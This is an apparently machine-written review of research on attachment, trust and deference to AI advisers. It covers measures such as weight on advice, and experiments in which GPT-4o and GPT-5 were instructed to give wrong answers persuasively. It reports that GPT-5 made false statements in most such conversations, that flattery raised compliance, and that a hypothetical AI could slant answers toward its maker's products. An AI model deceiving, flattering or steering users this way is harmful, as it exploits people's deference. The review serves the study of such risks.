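# Emotional attachment and deference to highly capable AI, and whether friendliness increases them

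## What attachment, trust and deference mean and how they are measured

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and keep people company. Some users grow emotionally attached to the system. Some replace their own judgement with the system's, which researchers call deference or, more often, reliance. A change to the system that produces one of these outcomes may not produce the other. Safety researchers care about both because, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, many of the risks from unreliable or misaligned AI arise when a person adopts the system's conclusion or acts on its advice.

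In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) recounts that users felt it understood them and that some asked for time alone with it. Using AI for company or emotional support is now common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, which found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% of them at least weekly. Only 5% had used a product made for companionship. Most had used general-purpose assistants, which people also ask about their health and work.

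### One question to an AI, and what can follow from it

Suppose Maria, a nurse, is offered a better-paid job in another city. She leans towards staying, but when she asks an AI system for advice, it recommends that she accept.

Trust is an attitude that Maria can hold without acting on it. She trusts the system if she thinks it knows a lot about careers and will serve her well. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

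Deference is the behaviour of adopting an AI's recommendation in place of one's own judgement or another adviser's. A woman who is leaning against a job offer but accepts it because an AI recommended it has deferred. If she had already been leaning towards accepting, an observer could not tell whether she had deferred, since she might have accepted without asking. Experiments on deference therefore concentrate on cases where the person and the AI disagree.

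Overreliance is deference to advice that is wrong, or worse than the alternative. Researchers can look up the answer to a factual question, but nobody can check the answer to Maria's, because nobody will see how her life would have gone had she stayed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes more generally that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Most experiments therefore use checkable questions, and it is uncertain how far their results extend to a decision like hers. Some earlier work suggests that people rely less on algorithms for subjective tasks. But *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 datasets, found that people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain matters, at least when they knew nothing special about the adviser. Those matters included things like stock forecasts, which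 are quite different from a decision about a career.

Persuasion is a change in attitude or confidence after a message. If Maria goes from 80% to 55% sure that she should stay, and still stays, the AI has somewhat persuaded her, but she has not deferred to it. Jones and colleagues recorded persuasion and deference separately. Their participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each conversation, so the researchers could see how far confidence had moved and whether the participant had ended up with the AI's answer. People also sometimes defer without being persuaded. Maria could accept the post while still doubting the advice, because the deadline is tonight and she is tired of thinking about it.

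Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks out the AI for comfort or company and feels distress at losing it. For example, Maria may open the app every evening to talk about her day, and feel bereft when a software update changes how it talks. The bond need not be mutual. Smith and colleagues note that people form one-sided (parasocial) attachments to celebrities, sports teams and fictional characters. A person can also be attached to an AI without deferring to it, just as most people have friends they love but would never ask for advice about money.

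In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" were used interchangeably, often without a definition. One study was presented as being about reliance but described emotional bonding. A result about "AI dependence" may therefore concern students who hand their coursework to a chatbot or lonely adults who talk to one at night, and readers can tell which only by checking the questionnaire items.

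### How people size up a machine

Much of the experimental work borrows from the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to explain how people see social groups. The model holds that people judge others mainly on warmth, meaning whether their intentions are good, and competence, meaning whether they can get things right. Someone can rate high on one and low on the other, as when people see a rival as able but cold. Researchers can apply this distinction to AI by changing a system's tone while keeping its answers the same, or the other way round.

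Warmth in an AI means a friendly, caring manner. It is easily confused with relationship-seeking and sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking AI, which shows a personality, jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences it has not had, discloses more about "itself" over time and signals that it is invested in the user. An AI that tells Maria her worries make sense is being warm, while one that tells her it has been thinking about her all day is relationship-seeking. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what the user believes or has done, whether or not it is right. A sycophantic system, whether warm or curt, would have praised Maria's plan to stay simply because she had one.

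Another theory concerns how people attribute minds to things. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to reason and plan) and experience (the capacity for sensation and emotion). Work on AI often calls the first dimension intelligence. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on twenty mental states, from memory and planning to fear and guilt. The ratings fell into the same two groups, and on average participants rated ChatGPT as moderately intelligent (59) and almost without feeling (12). *The Embodied Hijack* cites work in which people still attributed a mind to a system after learning that it was artificial.

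The two theories overlap only in part. Intelligence looks a lot like competence, but experience differs from warmth, because a person can find a chatbot friendly and be quite sure that it feels nothing. Making a system friendlier may or may not make it seem more conscious, and the two changes could have different effects on whether people take its advice.

Clifford Nass and colleagues offered a simpler account, called "computers are social actors". They found that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers, even if they don't believe anyone is there. People still type "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. This makes attachment harder to study, because a polite or affectionate act towards an AI may be just habit.

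### Measuring deference

For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight on advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Maria estimates a 40% chance that she will still be glad about the move in two years, and the AI estimates 80%. She then revises her estimate to 60%. Her weight on advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. The score is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it fully, negative for someone who moves away from it, and above 1 for someone who overshoots it. If Maria had agreed with the AI from the start, the denominator would be zero and the measure would be undefined.

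If adviser and judge are about equally good and reached their estimates independently, it is sensible for the judge to move halfway towards the adviser's estimate, so 0.5 is a natural benchmark. People usually move less than this, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues found that participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded expert.

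*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that the mean weight people give to advice may hide a mixture of strategies. If ten people each move 30% of the way towards the advice, the mean is 0.3, but it is also 0.3 if seven ignore the advice and three adopt it completely. The second case is more alarming for anyone worried about overreliance.

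When a question has only two possible answers, researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. They instead measure the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person drops their first answer for the adviser's. Colombatto and colleagues gave each participant 40 trials. In each trial, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The attributed answers actually came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control how good the advice was. The advice conflicted with the participant's first answer on about 39% of trials, and participants switched on 58% of those.

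This apparent deference barely improved participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, because the advice was only about as accurate as they were. When a participant and the advice disagree on a two-option question, one of them must be right, so the near-zero gain implies that roughly half of the switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The overall switch rate does not show this, so researchers measuring overreliance have to count switches towards wrong advice separately.

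Switch rates also depend heavily on which questions the researcher picks. Jones and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants never learned whether the AI had been right. The AI changed participants' answers in 89% of final trials in the first experiment, where they had started out unsure, and in 44% in the second, where they had started out confident. The experiments also differed because the AI always argued for the wrong answer at the end of the second one. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to compare switch rates from different studies and conclude that people now defer more.

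### Measuring attachment

Attachment is harder to observe, and most studies ask people about it. The most direct marker is separation distress. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week for four weeks to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also measured how understood people felt, how comfortable they were sharing personal things, and what the researchers called reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice. Acting on advice is deference by the definitions above, though here it is self-reported, so a rise in the reliance score does not by itself show a stronger bond.

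Because self-reports can mislead, the same researchers also tested whether participants would take a little time at the end of the study to say goodbye to their AI or just leave. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who left. Politeness might explain a good part of that 44%, as Nass and colleagues would predict. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, and politeness alone would not produce that difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

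Another approach starts from attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to describe the bond between infants and caregivers and which later psychologists extended to adult love. An attachment figure is someone to stay close to, a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) first tested whether AI fills these roles in a pilot survey of 56 young Chinese adults. They reported that 77% used AI as a safe haven, counting anyone who chose AI on either of two items. Of the 56, 42 would count on AI for advice and 11 wanted to be with it when upset, so the figure mostly reflects advice-seeking. Their 75% for a secure base looks like an error, since 9 and 22 people chose AI on the two items behind it, which is at most 55% of the sample.

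The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale consists of seven statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Four measure attachment anxiety, a strong need for emotional reassurance from the AI and a fear that its response will fall short. A typical item is the wish that the AI's feelings were as strong as one's own. Three measure attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness and a preference for keeping feelings from the AI. In the main sample of 242 people, anxiety averaged 2.3 and avoidance 4.0, so the typical respondent was keeping a distance rather than craving affection. Scores were moderately stable over a month, with a correlation of 0.69 for each dimension.

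The scale describes the style of a relationship but is a poor measure of its strength. Someone who uses AI as a calculator and doesn't need its affection scores low on anxiety, but so might someone who is calmly and deeply fond of it. Anxiety also had almost no correlation with how often people used AI (−0.03), so usage can't substitute for a measure of attachment.

### Why a trust score cannot stand in for behaviour

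Questionnaires measure trust well enough for some purposes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicts whether people intend to rely on the system, though that intention is also self-reported. According to the review, a high or low trust score cannot show that a person has good judgement.

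People's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much of its advice they take. Maria may trust the AI and still ignore it because she is sure of her own view. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that how much advice people take depends on both their confidence in their first decision and their trust in the advice. Or she may distrust the AI and follow it anyway because nothing else is available. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it. One complaint was "It's terrible at math", but AI was the only option when stuck on a problem at 2 in the morning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the possibility that people trust an AI merely because it tends to agree with them, in which case their trust would be weak evidence of the quality of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who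 thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in it but took no more of its advice.

The labels studies use add to the confusion. Jones and colleagues put "trust" in their title but largely measured whether people adopted the AI's answer, which is deference. What a study can show about Maria depends on what its participants did or rated, not on its title.

The question of whether friendliness makes people defer to highly capable AI involves three possible links. First, people may defer to a system more as it becomes, or seems, more capable. Second, friendliness may increase attachment, which researchers can test by varying a system's manner and seeing whether people come to miss it. Third, attachment may increase deference, so that people who would miss a system also follow its advice more, including when the advice is wrong. If the second and third links both hold, a friendly manner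 could increase deference even if the advice got no better.

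## Why people follow advice from an AI they think is competent

When an AI gives someone advice, that person has to judge roughly how often it is right, based on how fluently it writes, how confident it sounds, its reputation and its past performance. They then compare its reliability with their own and consider whether checking the answer is worth the effort, before they accept the advice, move partway towards it or reject it. Few people do this deliberately, and most of it probably takes a second or two. But people make different mistakes at each step, so preventing one mistake can leave the others in place.

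### Aversion and appreciation

Research on this began with much simpler machines, and two well-known results seem to conflict. In a 2015 study of what they called algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to bet on forecasts of, for example, how well MBA students would do. Participants could bet on a statistical model or on a human, often themselves. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen the human do worse.

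Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave people numerical advice on questions such as how much a stranger in a photograph weighed. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm err and had to choose one forecaster outright, while Logg's had seen no results and could move their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Logg's team also found that the preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people who made forecasts for a living. Aversion to algorithms therefore tends to appear when people have seen a machine fail or think they know the subject, and appreciation when they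 have no expertise and haven't seen how the machine performs. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom usually has neither the expertise nor a record of the chatbot's performance.

### Estimating how often the AI is right

The algorithms in those experiments gave numbers without explaining them. A chatbot can explain its advice and answer objections. This gives people more to judge it by, but may not help them judge it better. Jones and colleagues tested how well people judge such an adviser over several conversations. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

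In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The percentages below are the shares of participants whose final answer to the fifth question matched the AI's.

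| AI's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1, feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The figures are lower in the third experiment because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Participants who received feedback relied less on an adviser with a bad record, but without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The ten-point gap in the last column is small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated how often the AI had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right AI 3.0 and the always-wrong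 one 4.0, but any suspicion this reflected made no difference to what they did on the last question.

Trust started high in the fourth experiment, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and always gave feedback, although the researchers had expected it to start low and grow. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%. When the AI had been right half the time, it persuaded only 55%. When it had always been right, it persuaded 90%. The planned test found no significant difference between that figure and the starting level, although a fairer comparison made afterwards suggested a gain. People seem to rely on a chatbot at first and stop when they see it fail, as the older work on aversion would predict, but those who ask about a diet or a family quarrel may never find out that its advice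 was wrong.

If people give the record so little weight without feedback, the AI's explanations are the most likely reason they follow its advice. In the third experiment, a one-line hint naming an answer persuaded 17% of the participants who saw only the hint, compared with 42% for conversation. Participants in the fourth experiment weren't told whether their adviser was a person or a machine, though 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

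A long explanation with a calculation in it is normally a fair sign that someone knows the subject, but not when the adviser can give an equally plausible explanation for the wrong answer. When GPT-5 had to defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 96% of conversations.

Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, so their percentages may not apply to an ordinary assistant whose errors are unintended. They also warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

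Participants in the first experiment who had faced the always-wrong AI knew that it was unreliable but could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). This result matters more for safety than for everyday use, because people who cannot distinguish the two causes will have trouble choosing a remedy. Better information might correct honest errors but would do nothing about an AI instructed to mislead.

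### Comparing the AI with oneself

A bad adviser does less harm to someone who knows the answer and is sure of it. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, the AI's estimated success rate at persuading participants who had started out right fell from 82% for those halfway up the confidence scale to 60% for those near the top. Among those who had started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%, so confident people still mostly accepted a correction.

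When people were only half sure, the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point when the AI argued for it. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. The comparison between self and AI therefore works best for the people who least need advice. This is a problem for ordinary use, because people mostly consult a chatbot about things they don't already know.

In an experiment published in 2024 by Artur Klingbeil, Cassandra Grützner and Philipp Schreck, participants made decisions under uncertainty for real money. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment, which often left them and other people worse off.

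Logg's team had found that the preference for algorithms weakens when the alternative is a person's own judgement, but in Klingbeil's experiment it evidently stayed strong enough for people to follow the AI over their own judgement. The AI label did not seem to matter in the same way in the study by Jones and colleagues. About half of the participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely to switch than the rest. Perhaps the label matters more when the advice comes without an argument that people can judge for themselves.

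### Deciding whether to check

People ask an AI partly to save effort, and checking its answer takes effort. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a task to a tool but keeps reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator.

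Their experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. These puzzles suit the question well because anyone who stops to do the sum can easily catch a wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had an optional chat window with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then in ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the AI give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation. People with the chat window opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles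 right. Those with the AI got 71% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not.

The 80% figure makes people look more gullible than they were. The AI gave the wrong answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed the faulty AI would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. But that average includes people who never opened the chat. If the faulty advice hurt only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, a large drop for puzzles that take a minute of arithmetic.

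In the second experiment (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy fell, as expected, but they did not rely on the AI more, although a deadline should increase reliance if effort is what stops people from checking. They opened the chat on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a timer, and followed wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%). Typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, so the deadline made it harder to ask the AI as well as to check its answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

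In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group had more reason to check the advice. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because the group received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which caused the improvement, although the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback alone can help a good deal.

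Some people check an AI's advice more than others. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed faulty advice less often. Those who reported more trust in AI had opened the chat more and had been more likely to accept its mistakes. An AI's reputation may therefore also affect whether people check its advice, since they see less reason to check a system they think well of. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the puzzles, so relying on the AI may have raised people's trust in it. Other differences between people could also explain the pattern.

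### Adopting the advice

When advice comes as a number, people can move their own estimate part of the way towards it, and Bailey and colleagues found that they usually do. Moving a third of the way towards a terrible estimate does only a third of the damage that adopting it would. People can't compromise like this when they choose an answer to a puzzle or decide whether to take a job, and a lot of the advice they want from a chatbot is about choices like these.

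Adopting an AI's answer can also make people overconfident. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with access to the AI reported average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose. This could make people's later comparisons of themselves with the AI less reliable, because someone who mistakes the AI's answer for their own has no reason to trust the AI less when that answer is wrong.

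*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of advice on personal problems, which are closer than puzzles to the decisions people worry about. The researchers ran it with 2,302 UK adults for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In eight of the nine groups, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions in each group. The comparison group talked to it about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the AI's advice.

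Weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed a suggestion from the model. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. The 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6%, because some of that figure must reflect how easily people say yes to such a question. By topic, the rates were 73% for health, 71% for relationships and 65% for careers. All three are below the overall figure, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different base.

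Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. None of the other changes to its instructions made a clear difference.

The researchers did not record participants' plans before the conversation, so some who followed the advice may have been carrying out their own plans rather than deferring to the AI. However, participants followed advice somewhat more often when it surprised them, which suggests that the AI wasn't only repeating those plans.

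Luettgau and colleagues also say they saw no sign of algorithm aversion. But no human gave advice in the trial, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a friend's or a doctor's advice more than the AI's.

The paper's most worrying claim is that people were no less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher. A second AI system rated the main advice in each conversation for how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Participants reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no clear relation between stakes and following. However, the estimate leaned slightly towards less following at higher stakes, and its uncertainty range only just included zero, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. Following did vary with the severity of the problem, and was most common for problems of medium severity and least common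 for those participants called very severe, though 62% still said they had followed the advice in those cases.

People who followed the advice ended up no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not. Since this was equally true of advice about hobbies, it may reflect the sort of person who follows suggestions more than the value of the advice.

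The model's advice was mostly safe. A filter flagged 0.09% of its messages as potentially harmful and blocked them before participants saw them. A high rate of following advice is less alarming when the advice is sound, but the trial can't show how people would have responded to dangerous advice.

Consumer surveys and usage data cited by Luettgau and colleagues suggest that up to 20% of people who use chatbots like ChatGPT regularly ask them for personal advice. These figures do not show whether people believed or followed the advice, let alone whether it changed what they did. Asking people how much they trust AI on health or relationships would not show this either, since the students mentioned earlier relied heavily on AI despite reporting low trust in it.

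Friendliness may also play a role. In the trial, people followed the AI's advice more in conversations where it flattered them more, and Jones and colleagues found that an AI was more likely to win people over if it flattered them in its first message. Neither team varied flattery at random, so people already inclined to agree may simply have prompted more of it.

### Sensible deference, or an end to checking?

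All of this may have been sensible behaviour. People mostly know ChatGPT as a system that gets easy puzzles right, and the participants could not have known that the researchers had sabotaged it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better source can be the best policy.

The study's results support this more strongly than its wording does. Averaged over accurate and faulty trials, people with the AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people alone, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. Given the observed gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice, the AI would have improved average accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. Participants also rejected wrong advice nearly three times as often as correct advice (20% against 7%), so at least some of them were checking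 it.

Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI more than is sensible. In the third experiment, a small payment and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which participants caught the AI's mistakes, so many people in the control group presumably could have caught more than they did. Because the puzzle had no prize, it may have been reasonable for them to check only when given a reason to. That explanation is much weaker for someone deciding whether to leave a job or stop a medicine, who already has a strong reason to check. If people checked in proportion to what they stood to lose, they should have followed advice noticeably less often as the stakes rose in the personal-advice trial, and they did not clearly do so. But the researchers could not assign serious problems at random, and the AI may have been more careful with them, so this evidence against sensible deference is only moderate.

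Participants' deference is harder to justify when they got no feedback. Relying on an unfamiliar adviser at first is reasonable if similar advisers have usually been right. But a sensible person would revise that trust as evidence came in, and participants had some evidence. Jones and colleagues chose questions for the early conversations that participants felt sure about, and the always-wrong AI contradicted participants on the ones they had right. These participants resisted the AI more often in those conversations than participants with the always-right AI did. Yet they followed it just as often as the other group when they reached a question they were unsure of, so they had checked individual claims without drawing any conclusion about the AI that made them.

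This suggests that people have more trouble revising their trust in an AI than deciding whether to trust it initially. They still evaluate particular answers, especially on subjects they know, but they are poor at tracking how reliable the AI has been unless someone tells them which answers were right. Nobody will do that for Maria's question about the job, or for most questions like it, so people who formed a high opinion of the AI on easier questions could keep it through a long run of bad advice.

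## What changes when the AI knows more than the person

In most of the experiments described so far, the adviser was no better than the participants, or the researchers had instructed it to give wrong advice. But a chatbot may know more than the person asking it about a drug interaction or a tax rule, and then following its advice could be good sense. The system's greater knowledge might also change how the person feels about it, and so affect attachment as well as deference.

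### Respect, liking and unease

People often want the company of those whose skill they admire. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), explained this as an adaptation for learning. Natural selection favoured people who could identify and copy the most successful members of their group. Copying a good hunter or healer takes a lot of time near them, so learners also evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves, offering deference in exchange for access. Newcomers could then save effort by copying whomever others already deferred to. Henrich and Gil-White distinguished this freely given deference from dominance, where people submit because they fear harm.

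Even for humans, the evidence that prestige goes with real skill is mixed. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) reviewed studies of the question. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, the strength of his bow draw and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one team found that villagers respected good hunters, while another found no link between men's standing and their knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded that most of these studies measured prestige or skill too loosely to settle the question.

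If the theory carried over to AI, people would pay attention to a highly capable system, copy it and seek its company. They might also take a chatbot's huge number of users as a sign that it is worth copying. One part of the theory fits AI badly. People court an expert because the expert's time is scarce, but a chatbot answers anyone at any hour, so nobody has to win its favour. An evolved disposition to court experts might operate anyway, just as people say "please" to chatbots, but that is a guess.

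Experiments with AI have mostly tested deference. There is much less evidence that ability makes people like a system, and some of it comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue with people about British policy, either at full speed or at the pace and length of a human typist. Participants rated the full-speed version about 12 points higher out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt more understood by it (7 points) and enjoyed the conversation more (6 points), even though they found it less human. People therefore seem to have liked the AI more when it gave them more information. But both versions used the same models and differed in speed and length, and enjoying a 14-minute conversation is much weaker than attachment.

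Superior ability can also put people off. In a 2016 experiment by Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues, participants watched a video of either a very humanlike robot or a more mechanical one. Those who saw the humanlike robot found it more threatening than the others found the mechanical one, but only if they had been told that such robots could outperform humans. People may therefore feel that a machine threatens human distinctiveness when it both looks human and outperforms humans.

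Unease at machine minds seems to come mainly from the idea that machines can feel. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2012 that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan and act. A system that only reasons better than its users might not provoke the same unease. It is uncertain how these results apply to a text chatbot, which has no face or body.

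### When deferring pays

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. This means the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities gives the expected results for 1,000 questions. The last column shows the results for the same person with an AI that is right 99% of the time.

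| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 594 |
| Only the AI right | 360 | 396 |
| Only the person right | 60 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 4 |
| AI's share of disagreements | 360 of 420 (86%) | 396 of 402 (98.5%) |

The person and the 90%-accurate AI disagree on 42% of questions, and the AI is right in 86% of those disagreements. A person who always sides with the AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, compared with 600 if they always trust their own answer.

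People know some subjects better than others, so a flat 60% is too crude. If p is the person's chance of being right on a particular question and a is the AI's, then:

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

This equals one half when p equals a, so the person should keep their own answer only on questions where they are more likely to be right than the AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person would have to be right more than 99 times in 100. Feeling 99% sure is not enough, because people who feel that sure are often wrong more than once in a hundred.

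The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. If errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight on advice is the person's squared typical error divided by the sum of the person's and the adviser's squared typical errors. For someone whose errors are typically three times as large as the AI's, the best weight is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, which means moving 90% of the way towards the AI's estimate. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved 48% of the way towards the estimates of advisers who sounded expert. If people treated a far superior AI the same way, they would defer too little.

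### Where the argument breaks down

The AI's errors and the person's are unlikely to be independent, because language models learn largely from human writing and may pick up misconceptions their users already hold. This overlap doesn't weaken the case for siding with the AI in a disagreement. An AI that is right 90% of the time, paired with a person who is right 60% of the time, would be right in every disagreement if it made all its errors on questions the person also got wrong. If it made them only on questions the person got right, it would still be right in 80% of disagreements.

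Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. When the person agrees with the system that is right 90% of the time, they are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 86% if the person shares all of the AI's errors. The same problem affects a second opinion from another AI. When two 90% systems agree, they are right almost 99% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% if they make the same ones. People who ask two chatbots trained on similar text may therefore learn almost nothing from the second answer while thinking they have checked the first.

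The accuracy figure also comes from a particular set of questions. An AI could be right about 90% of medical facts and no better than a coin toss at predicting whether Maria, the nurse with the job offer, would be happy in a new city. If she could predict that correctly 60% of the time, she would be right in 60% of their disagreements and would do worse by deferring. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, prestige theory predicts that people copy prestigious individuals even outside their field. If that applies to AI, people could defer to a system about their marriages because it solves hard mathematics.

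An AI with aims other than helping its users could do them more harm than another system, even if it made no more mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. One makes scattered mistakes, while the other gives wrong answers only when someone asks whether to buy its maker's products. A test that counts errors would rate them equally, but deferring to the second could do users much more harm. A system that knows more than its users could also more easily give wrong answers that they can't detect.

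As the AI improves, its remaining errors also become harder for a person to catch. In 1,000 questions, a person using the 90% system has 60 chances to correct it and 360 chances to reject a right answer. Overriding the system improves their score only if they are more than six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With the 99% system, they would have to be more than 66 times as likely. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected wrong advice about three times as often as correct advice, or about five times as often when they received a payment and feedback. The comparison is rough because those participants didn't first give an answer of their own, but people would clearly need to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

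The calculation also gives every question equal weight, but one wrong dose of a medicine can matter more than a hundred right answers about film directors. It may be worth checking high-stakes answers against a source that doesn't share the AI's errors, such as a laboratory test, and accepting the rest. People who defer on everything may also lose the skill that made them right 60% of the time, which would leave them less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

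### Whether a person's own reasons should still count

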